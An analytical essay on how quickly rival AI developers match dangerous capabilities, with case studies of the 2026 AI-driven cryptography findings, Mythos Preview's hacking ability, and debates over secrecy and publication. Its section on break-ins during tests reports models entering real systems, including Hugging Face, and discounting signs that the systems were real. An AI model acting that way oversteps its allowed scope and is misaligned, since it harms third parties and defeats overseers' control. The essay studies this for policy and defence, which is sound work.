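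According to the essay, invention is unlikely to help small developers catch up much, because testing ideas takes computing power, some methods work better in larger models, and OpenAI and Google introduced most of the major advances. Scarcity does push small developers to be inventive, though, and DeepSeek has devised several efficient methods. Copying helps them more, although the leaders can also copy from them. But MiniMax and Z.AI use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they cannot simply copy the leaders' results.

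Distillation is the most promising of the three because it mainly helps those who are behind. Epoch AI guesses that it lets a follower do several times more with the same computing power, but doubts that it makes up for a tenfold gap. The evidence is thin. The open model Olmo 3 beat comparable models while using a sixth as much training data, but its developers didn't rely on distillation alone.

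A rough formula shows what this would mean for the lag. Suppose that a model's capability depends only on effective computing power (computing power multiplied by efficiency), and that this grows g-fold a year for leaders and followers alike. A follower with 1/k of the leader's effective computing power is then behind by

lag in years = log k / log g

If g is 10, a tenfold gap means a lag of 12 months. If distillation reduces the gap to threefold, the lag falls to about six months, close to the measured lags. If g is 4, the same two gaps give lags of 20 and 10 months. The values of g are assumptions, so the agreement with the measured lags when g is 10 is only suggestive. But the formula explains how a developer can remain far behind in computing power without falling further behind in time. Epoch AI similarly suspects that the lag has stayed fairly steady because the computing gap has.

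Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 follows this pattern. It scored within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release the previous August, with about an eleventh of the training computation if the speculative estimate for GPT-5 is right. But by then OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, which scored nearly four points more than GPT-5.

Distillation can save much more computing power if a developer wants only one narrow ability. Epoch AI compared the distilled Qwen models with ordinary ones and found a several-fold saving on the science test but more than a hundredfold saving on the mathematics test. Part of that may reflect tuning to the test, but a single dangerous ability could still spread sooner than one would expect from an index of general capability.

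In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI expected that the gap between American and Chinese developers would not narrow much for two or three years. Three months later, Kimi K3 lagged by about five months on Epoch AI's index, which is within the range measured since 2023, although the model had seemed to contradict the forecast. Epoch AI also wrote that the gap might widen, because the leaders can use their best models to speed up their own research before anyone else has models as good.

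American policy may widen the gap sooner. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that if the company lost this access entirely, its major releases could come a year or more apart instead of six months. That change alone would add about three months to its average lag, even if each new model were as close to the leaders on release day as K3 was. Z.AI has responded by economising. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three to four times as large.

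## Dangerous capabilities found by more than one AI developer

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Neither had published its result, so neither could have worked from the other's paper or released model. The case is therefore a better test of independent discovery than most of the lags between AI developers, but it is still imperfect because the companies disclosed very little and may not have found the same thing.

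Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published the same short statement on their websites. Their researchers found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and both companies promptly told the US government. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so they must be addressed by switching to other algorithms rather than by correcting a program. The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms from the US standards agency NIST that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. The companies wrote that the findings are not an immediate threat to the public.

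OpenAI and Anthropic did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, says that neither the companies nor the government has revealed whether the weaknesses break an algorithm completely or only undermine some of the assumptions behind it. Johnson thinks the statement suggests that the companies' AI is not close to completely breaking any modern cryptography.

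### Why nobody outside can calculate the lag

Outsiders cannot tell which company got its result first, or by how much, because both announced on the same day and neither has disclosed how long it waited to announce. Anthropic could have had its result in July and OpenAI in November, or both could have succeeded in the same week of October, and the public would have read the same statement. The phrase "in recent months" probably rules out a lag of a year, but little else.

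Politics and the press influenced the date of the statement more than research did. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and the Trump administration coordinated their statements that Saturday to calm fears after a week of alarming and confusing warnings. Two days earlier, the Financial Times had already reported that both companies had made such findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

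Each company presumably has records of when its model first produced the result, and the government knows when each report arrived. A lawsuit or an official inquiry could make these dates public, just as the patent contest over YBCO brought out laboratory records that nobody had published in 1987.

It is also unclear whether the two companies found the same weakness. Their statement would be true if each had found a different weakness in a different algorithm. Officials' wording does not settle this, because the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote of "discoveries", while Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that "there has been a discovery". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes both. If the weaknesses are different, there is no lag to measure,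 and the case shows that two developers had a similar ability at about the same time, not that they made the same discovery.

### Shared causes

News reports described the discoveries as independent, but the companies themselves said "separately". That is a weaker claim, because the same influences can lead two groups working separately to the same discovery.

One of these is training data. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), a set of conference slides from August, notes that developers train their models on the main public archives of cryptography papers and on published code. It adds that mathematics is ideal for training by trial and error, because a program can check the answers. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore probably gave their models much the same knowledge of cryptography and used similar methods to improve the models' mathematical ability. Their released models have also reached similar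 levels of general ability within weeks of each other, so both companies' models could be expected to become capable of such work at about the same time.

Another possible cause is a public hint from Anthropic. On 28 July, a date inferred from *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, the company announced its attack on the signature scheme HAWK, then under review as a post-quantum standard. It released the full technical details with code. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that HAWK had survived two years of expert review and that Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, working largely on its own. For the smallest test version, the attack cut the work needed to recover a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of roughly 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme.

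After that, any developer knew that an AI model could find a weakness that specialists had missed. This may have drawn groups into the area without giving them the next result, as the Zurich paper did in the race for YBCO. It did not reveal that any algorithm in current use had a weakness, or which one. It could have influenced OpenAI's search only if that search started after July, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether it did.

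By October, rumours made it easier for each company to guess what the other was doing. Birch passed on a report that large AI companies had begun discreetly testing whether their latest internal models could break important cryptographic protocols. He also found it curious that OpenAI's list of 376 new mathematical papers included none on cryptography. But a company that suspected a rival was searching still would not know whether there was anything to find.

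Information could also have passed between the companies through officials. Unless the two reports arrived together, the government knew of the first result before the second company reported its own. Nothing suggests that anyone passed on a hint, but even asking a company whether it had tested a particular algorithm would have been one.

Under the formula for searchers who share a clue, two developers who each have an 80% chance of following the same clue count as about 1.4 independent searchers. If the chance is 50%, they count as 1.75. Nobody outside the companies can estimate the real figure.

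Some shared causes matter much less than others, though, for predicting when a third developer will find the same weaknesses. Every large developer has the published papers, the training methods and the news about HAWK, so their influence on both companies is no reason to expect others to fail. But if the second company had help from a leak at the first, or a hint from an official, its discovery would be little evidence about what a developer without that help could do.

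This was most likely independent discovery with strong shared causes. The evidence that the companies worked separately is moderate. It rests on their own word, but the government received both reports and was well placed to notice a false account. The companies also had a reason to make the claim, because separate discoveries by two companies make restricting their cryptographic research look less useful. In the same statement they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs", which Johnson reads as a response to calls for such restrictions. The evidence that neither company had any hint is weak.

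### What the agencies confirmed

On 2 December, three days before the companies' statement, NSA (2026) advised the operators of the most sensitive US government systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency described the discoveries, alongside the prospect of quantum computers, as a significant threat. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that, on the same day, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices stated that the discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat".

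The two messages can both be true, because an organisation can have reason to hurry even if nobody can yet use the weaknesses. Some devices have cryptography built into their hardware and may be difficult or impossible to update. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

In Britain, Whitehouse confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new, valid and related to algorithms currently in use. He declined to name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and he referred the question of who had made the discovery to the NSA. The NCSC advised organisations to act urgently on the migration timelines it had already published. The NCSC's confirmation is weaker evidence than a second laboratory's would be, because it learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not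 describe any British attempt to reproduce it.

The agencies' statements are good evidence that at least one discovery is real, but they do not help to show that the two companies worked separately.

They also gave everyone else a hint. Since 2 December, other developers and foreign governments have been in roughly the position of the laboratories that heard Houston's announcement in February 1987. They don't know the name of the algorithm, which is the equivalent of the elements in YBCO.

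Some people who knew more gave hints. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a post by Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who wrote that his company had been briefed. He advised readers to assume that the problem concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of older public-key cryptography. This may reveal little, since a large quantum computer would break both families anyway and the post-quantum standards exist to replace them. The next day, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from one elliptic curve (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*). Their announcement is more specific, but it could be a precaution.

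Mowshowitz's timeline also shows that the hint came before the official warning. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain that AI companies were withholding major cryptographic results. A third developer that announces the same weaknesses will therefore need records from before that date to show convincingly that it found them independently and not by following a hint.

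Part of the confusion that week came from papers Anthropic published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. The main result was a method that would in theory be faster on a quantum computer, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Whitehouse said the secret discovery was "not in the same ballpark", and the companies later confirmed that it was unrelated to the papers.

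A leak can require very little information, as happened with one of the lattice papers. On 29 November the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed, posted a hash of the paper's title. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and anyone who guesses the text can check the guess by hashing it. Somebody had recovered the title by the next morning, about eleven hours before Anthropic announced the papers.

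### Google DeepMind and 1024-bit RSA

A month before the joint statement, Google DeepMind had published its own cryptographic results on RSA, whose security depends on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers that were multiplied to produce a very large number. In the obsolete version it studied, this number is 1,024 bits long, or just over 300 digits. Modern systems nearly always use at least 2,048 bits. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that these longer keys remain secure.

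WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) describes two findings, which the company announced on 6 November. One is about forging digital signatures, and the other is a way to break many keys of the same length with less computation. AI agents did the work under human guidance, and two outside specialists, Nadia Heninger and Emmanuel Thomé, took part. The largest improvements, a factor of about 1,600 for one kind of forgery and about 30 for each additional key, are theoretical estimates.

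The only large computation that Google DeepMind's agents ran is a clear case of replication. In September, another group had reported forging a signature with a 1,024-bit test key in a five-month experiment. According to Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, the agents used the same key and algorithm and got the result in 3.2 days. They wrote about 33,500 lines of code and ran 336 experiments, and no human had to debug the program by hand.

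The speed is less impressive than it looks. The agents took 3.2 days instead of five months, which is about 47 times faster, but they reduced the computation only 3.5-fold, from the equivalent of 1,380 years on one processor core to 391. Most of the rest of the speedup probably came from using up to 300,000 cores at once. The agents also had an easier task, because they used a program in place of the earlier group's hardware device, and the test problem was known in advance. Like IBM's four days of work on YBCO in 1987, this was a fast replication by a team with a lot of equipment.

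The lag was about two months, counted from September, when the earlier group reported its result. The evidence for replication is strong because the recipe was public and the test was the same. Google DeepMind's other results are new methods, so they do not match anyone else's discovery. Nothing published suggests a connection between them and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found.

The table lists the main results that AI developers announced in the second half of 2026.

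| Announced | Developer | Subject | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Anthropic | HAWK | no, a candidate standard |
| by 19 September | Anthropic | RSA-896 | no, a test number |
| 6 November | Google DeepMind | 1,024-bit RSA | only in old systems |
| 30 November | Anthropic | lattices | yes, but not at the key sizes affected |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | undisclosed | yes |

An Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle computer chips to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number. This broke a record that was only 16 days old (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). The result was a public sign that AI could help with attacks on RSA, and it came seven weeks before Google DeepMind's announcement.

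Three leading American developers announced new cryptographic results within about four months, which fits the view that several developers became able to do such work at about the same time. The 101 days between Anthropic's first announcement and Google DeepMind's don't show that Google DeepMind was behind, because the two companies attacked different systems with different amounts of human help.

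### Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

In hacking, a second developer repeats the first's result when its model becomes as skilled, not when it finds the same flaw. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking skill. In a June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better the model was in practice at finding them.

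Seven months ahead of trend means that progress at the earlier rate would have reached the same level in about November 2026. It does not mean that Anthropic led its rivals by seven months, because a rival could also have been ahead of the trend or had a strong unreleased model. YBCO was much further ahead of its own trend, and its discoverers' lead lasted only weeks.

The earliest dated sign that a model had matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the "critical" cybersecurity rating OpenAI gave its Astra model in September. If Astra was by then as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, OpenAI caught up at most about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, or between six and seven months after 24 February, when Anthropic's staff first had access to it. But OpenAI used its own scale, so Astra may still have been behind. An earlier internal OpenAI model might already have matched Mythos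 Preview.

Kimi K3 provides a better lower limit on how long Chinese and open-weight models take to catch up. Kimi K3, a Chinese model and one of the strongest open-weight models, did much worse than the leading models in the British and American governments' hacking tests, so it had still not caught up three months after Anthropic's announcement.

Open-weight models have usually been six to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. At that lag, they would have matched Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. But the usual lag is behind models that were roughly on trend, and Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend. If open-weight models also have to make up those seven months, the lag becomes 13 to 14 months, and they would match it in May or June 2027. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different tests. It also assumes that open-weight developers keep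 to their old pace, and a developer that trained a model specifically for hacking could be faster.

The classification is least certain here. Anthropic did not publish a recipe for Mythos Preview, so a developer that matched it would not be replicating it. OpenAI knew from April that such a model existed, so under a strict definition any later match by OpenAI would be a rediscovery from a hint. But the hint probably helped little, because every leading developer already expected its next model to be better at programming and therefore at hacking, whereas few people in 1986 expected a copper oxide to superconduct. The companies were also training models of similar size, and their models had been about equally capable for months. OpenAI would probably have reached this level at about the same time even if Anthropic had said nothing, although the evidence for that is indirect. A smaller developer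 that changed its plans because of Mythos Preview would be a clearer example of rediscovery from a hint.

### Break-ins during tests

In the summer of 2026, models from four American companies broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September, and Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems.

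More than one developer encountered the same hazard as well as the same ability. Developers test hacking by giving a capable model a target and trying to keep the model off the real internet, but that separation can fail. In Anthropic's four cases, the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real.

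These incidents are strong evidence that all four companies' models could break into at least some real systems without a rival's method, but weak evidence that the models were equally skilled, because the targets differed and some may have been badly protected. The announcement dates also don't show how far one company lagged behind another. The first disclosures gave the other companies a reason to search their records for similar cases, so the announcements may have come close together even if the models had acquired the ability months apart.

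## What a short lead means for secrecy, release and defence

A developer that finds a dangerous capability first may have only weeks or months before a rival finds it too. People who accept this still disagree about how to use the time. Some would prepare for the capability to spread, others would try to delay its spread by guarding methods, models and computer chips, and others would publish because they expect the knowledge to help defenders more than attackers.

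### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain the spread with a simple model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. A model's performance depends on how much money its developer spends on computing power for training:

performance = f(spending)

The function f rises over time because chips get cheaper and better methods need fewer operations. The price of a given amount of AI computing halved about every two years, and the number of operations needed for a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of getting the same result about 3.6-fold a year. This fits the paper's example, where the cost of training a program to 93% accuracy on that test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 3.8-fold a year.

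As training becomes more efficient, more developers can afford any given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer gets more performance for the same money (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore reach each new capability first, and have moved on to others by the time an individual can afford to train a model with it. If efficiency rises 3.6-fold a year, someone with a hundredth of the leader's budget would reach the same capability a little over three and a half years later.

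Open-weight models have lagged by only four to seven months, partly because developers copy from one another. The simple model excludes such copying, since it assumes that developers use only models they have trained themselves. Leaders can still widen the gap by spending more each year and keeping their methods private.

Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users the "critical period". Leaders can use their better models for defence during this period, but this works less well if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so later improvements hardly mattered and followers could catch up. The leaders' remaining advantage would be having enough chips to run more copies of their models. Some capabilities may also favour attackers, since even an excellent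 protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly worse model.

### Preparing for the capability to spread

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" and distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. A government can follow the most advanced models by watching only a few developers with enormous computing clusters. But to stop anyone from having a model that could help a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil put anyone with a large plot of land under suspicion.

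She concludes that trying to prevent the spread indefinitely would be intrusive and ineffective. Governments and companies should use the buffer to train the operators of vital infrastructure, build the best models into widely used security software and plan for recovery from attacks. Her argument is about people misusing AI. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

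*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides such measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. For example, a company facing criminals who use AI to write deceptive emails could make its employees' addresses harder to find (avoidance), train employees to recognise the emails (defence), and keep false documents among the real ones so that stolen files are less useful (remedy). None of these measures requires control over who has the AI. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than was used to train GPT-3.

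The main objection is that society may adapt too slowly. Bernardi and colleagues note that it took decades to act on the dangers of smoking. Toner accepts that several new threats within a few years could be too many, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in public hands much better at hacking, which would leave almost no time to adapt.

She replies that even a short buffer is worth using, and that developers can lengthen it by delaying general release, and forecasters by warning of a capability before anyone has it. Defenders who start work six months before a capability appears gain those six months, however fast the rivals are. In cryptography, for example, specialists had prepared for quantum computers, so organisations that needed to replace vulnerable algorithms in December 2026 already had new standards to move to.

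### Buying time

Toner's main opponents are Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. As she describes their plan, governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard the parameters of dangerous models, and technical safeguards would stop the models from helping attackers. On this view, enough people want to cause mass harm that some will try, and a single success could kill thousands or millions, so the only adequate answer is to keep such people from getting the models.

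Delay can also help the developer. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, imagines an AI that needs six months of extra work to make it controllable, which can begin only once the rest of the system is finished. A developer a year ahead could pause to do this work, but one only weeks ahead would lose its lead by pausing, perhaps to a less careful rival.

Critics object to how much nonproliferation demands. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* points out that nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, international inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas a trained AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy.

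Restrictions can also hinder defenders. According to OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*, AI companies' vetting programmes and guardrails now obstruct legitimate network defenders. In June 2026 the US government went further, putting export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, partly because of a report that users could get round their guardrails.

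Supporters of nonproliferation can reply that a temporary delay needs much less enforcement than a permanent ban. The largest training runs need up to hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which creates a physical bottleneck. Toner accepts that export controls could limit who builds such clusters, though they cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement. She also supports the current practice of keeping the best models private for a time. When she presses supporters of nonproliferation, they often turn out to want a delay of only a year or two, so much of the dispute is about how long the restrictions should last.

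A modest delay helps most when the defence is quick. In the earlier example of ten competing groups, the average lead was 2.2 months. If restrictions halved every rival's speed, the average lead would double to 4.4 months, and the chance of finishing a three-month repair programme before a rival caught up would rise from about 26% to 51%. A three-year programme would almost certainly be too late either way.

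### Hiding a method, or hiding that there is a result

A discoverer can hide how it got a result, or that it got one at all. Hiding only the method, as Chu's group did for two weeks in 1987, still gives rivals a hint. Anthropic and OpenAI did the same in their joint statement, which left out the methods and dates. The dates could also have helped rivals, by suggesting how capable a model has to be to find the weaknesses.

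The companies and the government could hardly have kept the existence of the weaknesses secret while asking others to hurry, because organisations need a reason to bring forward an expensive change. But a vague warning helps rivals less than a specific one and may mislead them. Shao (2026), in *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough, NSA urges national security systems*, reported the NSA's warning alongside Anthropic's public work on lattices. The two turned out to be unrelated, so a rival who assumed a connection would have searched in the wrong place.

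A drop in publication can also hint to rivals which research matters. During the Second World War, TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had so little non-secret research to print that it came out once a month instead of twice. The same item said atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret. A foreign physicist could have learned from this which subject mattered, though not what the Americans had found.

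Partial disclosure gives others a starting point. The official American history of the atomic bomb was meant to show the project's scientists what they could safely discuss, and it barely mentioned plutonium chemistry. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes how a group of physicists in Pennsylvania based seminars on the history and worked out as much as they could of what it omitted. By early 1946 they had compiled their notes into a book manuscript that covered sensitive topics.

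### Physicists and fission, 1939 and 1940

A few physicists tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret before any government asked them to. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs the attempt from letters, telegrams and interviews. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, led the attempt. He feared a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, releasing more neutrons that split further nuclei. Whether this could happen depended on how many neutrons each split released.

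Szilard first approached Enrico Fermi at Columbia University, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might later send a telegram asking Joliot to withhold results. No telegram came for weeks, so in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard's group had independently found the same thing and sent its papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March. No other group was doing a similar experiment.

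Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to have the journal delay those papers. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf telegraphed a full proposal to the French. Physicists would submit papers as usual to establish who was first, but journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

Leading physicists in Britain agreed, but Joliot refused. His group doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement and feared losing credit and research money if others published first. They had also read a news release wrongly suggesting that physicists in Washington had already announced the same discovery. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official history, instead attributes his refusal to a letter that the *Physical Review* had received before all the Americans had joined.

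On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and both countries began official research. The plan to keep the neutron results secret had needed only two groups to agree, and it failed because one refused.

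Secrecy worked better in 1940, after Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs. A simple nuclear reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and carbon turned out to be suitable. Fermi thought it absurd to keep the figure secret, but agreed when George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, asked him to. Later that year, German scientists made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

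The physicists could not have known that the Germans would make this mistake, and a better measurement in Germany would have made the secret useless. Secrecy helped because the measurement was difficult. By contrast, a rival who learned the names of the three metals in YBCO in 1987 could make it in days. The Germans also knew about fission, so the Americans were protecting a specific result, not the whole subject.

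Even then, secrecy was incomplete. In May 1940 Louis Turner at Princeton agreed to withhold a paper predicting that a reactor could produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. The next month, the *Physical Review* published a paper on the first step of the same process, because the two Berkeley physicists who wrote it had not seen its connection with fission. Protests helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a committee that reviewed American papers on fission before publication. It promised to publish withheld papers later with their original dates, so that their authors would get credit. According to APS News (2024), three leading physicists were still debating in the 1940s when to publish some of the secret research.

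### Publishing to help defenders

The case for publishing comes largely from computer security. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how AI researchers applied this case in 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that the delay was futile. A team at the University of Washington published Grover, a generator of fake news, so that others could study such text and learn to detect it. These researchers argued that attackers would build such tools anyway and that defenders needed access to prepare.

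Shevlane and Dafoe accept this reasoning for many software flaws, because a programmer can often write a fix within weeks and users' computers may install it automatically. They doubt it holds as often for AI. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive by phone. The attack worked because people recognise one another by voice, which a software update cannot easily change.

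Publication helps only attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Which attackers are in this zone depends on what the researcher releases. A new idea mostly helps skilled groups, working code helps less skilled ones, and trained parameters help those who cannot afford the computing power for training. Defenders benefit only if they learn something new, a solution exists and people can adopt it. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedies were to replace the locks or give up master keys.

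Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same result, because if every researcher relied on it, everything would be published. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The same objection applies to anyone who treats the short lags between AI developers as a reason to release a dangerous model.

Supporters of openness can answer that secrecy prevents outsiders from checking a project's safety work and may let a few companies keep the benefits for themselves. Bostrom takes both points seriously and favours openness about safety methods and goals, but he warns that sharing code and scientific ideas would narrow the gaps between competitors and make it harder for any of them to pause.

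What to publish therefore depends on the case. Attackers gained little when Anthropic published its full attack on HAWK, because nobody relied on the scheme yet. The weaknesses announced in December affect cryptography in use, and replacing it takes more work than installing an update. Most defenders need to know that they should switch, but not how the attack works. Announcing the weaknesses without the method gives them most of the benefit of full publication while helping attackers much less.

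### Can the defence finish by mid-2027?

Anthropic and OpenAI say they have brought forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. The end of June is just under seven months after the announcement on 5 December 2026, and critical systems should be ready sooner.

How this compares with the likely lead depends on when a hostile group finds the weaknesses, which nobody knows. Suppose that no such group had found them by 5 December and that the first to do so will take L months on average, with the same chance of success each month. Then the chance that a defence taking D months finishes first is exp(−D/L), as in the formula for the lead.

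The table uses assumed times of three months for critical systems, seven months for the companies' full move and three years for a slower organisation. Five months is roughly Kimi K3's lag, and 12 months is close to the forecast for when a Chinese model will match Mythos Preview. The two-month row represents a very close race, and the 24-month row a much less close one.

| Average time until a hostile group succeeds | Three-month defence finishes first | Seven-month defence finishes first | Three-year defence finishes first |
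|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 22% | 3% | practically never |
| 5 months | 55% | 25% | under 0.1% |
| 12 months | 78% | 56% | 5% |
| 24 months | 88% | 75% | 22% |

The companies would need an average lead of about ten months for an even chance of finishing in time, and about five and a half years for a 90% chance. The slowest organisations are much worse off, which is a reason to repair the most important systems first.

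These figures are probably too pessimistic about the first few months, because a rival may need to train a stronger model before it can begin. If nobody could succeed in the first three months and the average were still 12 months, the seven-month defence would finish first 64% of the time instead of 56%. Turning a weakness into a usable attack may also take much more work. But if the weaknesses affect encryption, changing algorithms will not protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. Keeping information secret for ten years would then require a lead of more than ten years.

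### Would slowing the research have helped?

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues that slowing legitimate research does not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supports caution about disclosure, but distinguishes it from slowing discovery itself. Fermi and Szilard made the same distinction in 1940, when they withheld results but continued their experiments. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field.

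She is very likely right that slower research would not prevent such discoveries, but it might delay them. If adversaries depend on published methods, leaked results or answers from American models, slowing American research would slow them too. But if they work independently, it would mostly mean that defenders learn of the danger later.

The same formula gives a rough test of whether the discovery helps the defenders. Suppose an adversary working alone would need 36 months on average, and the companies would also take 36 months to change their cryptography without the discovery. The adversary would then have a 63% chance of succeeding first. With the warning, the companies need only seven months, and the adversary's chance falls to 18%. But if news of the discovery makes the adversary ten times faster, its chance rises to 86%, which is higher than it would have been without the discovery.

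Under these assumptions, the warning is worth giving if it speeds up the defence by a larger factor than it speeds up the attack. The break-even factor is 36/7, or about five. For an organisation that can only shorten its move from 36 months to 24, the factor is 1.5, so even a weak hint to attackers could leave it worse off.
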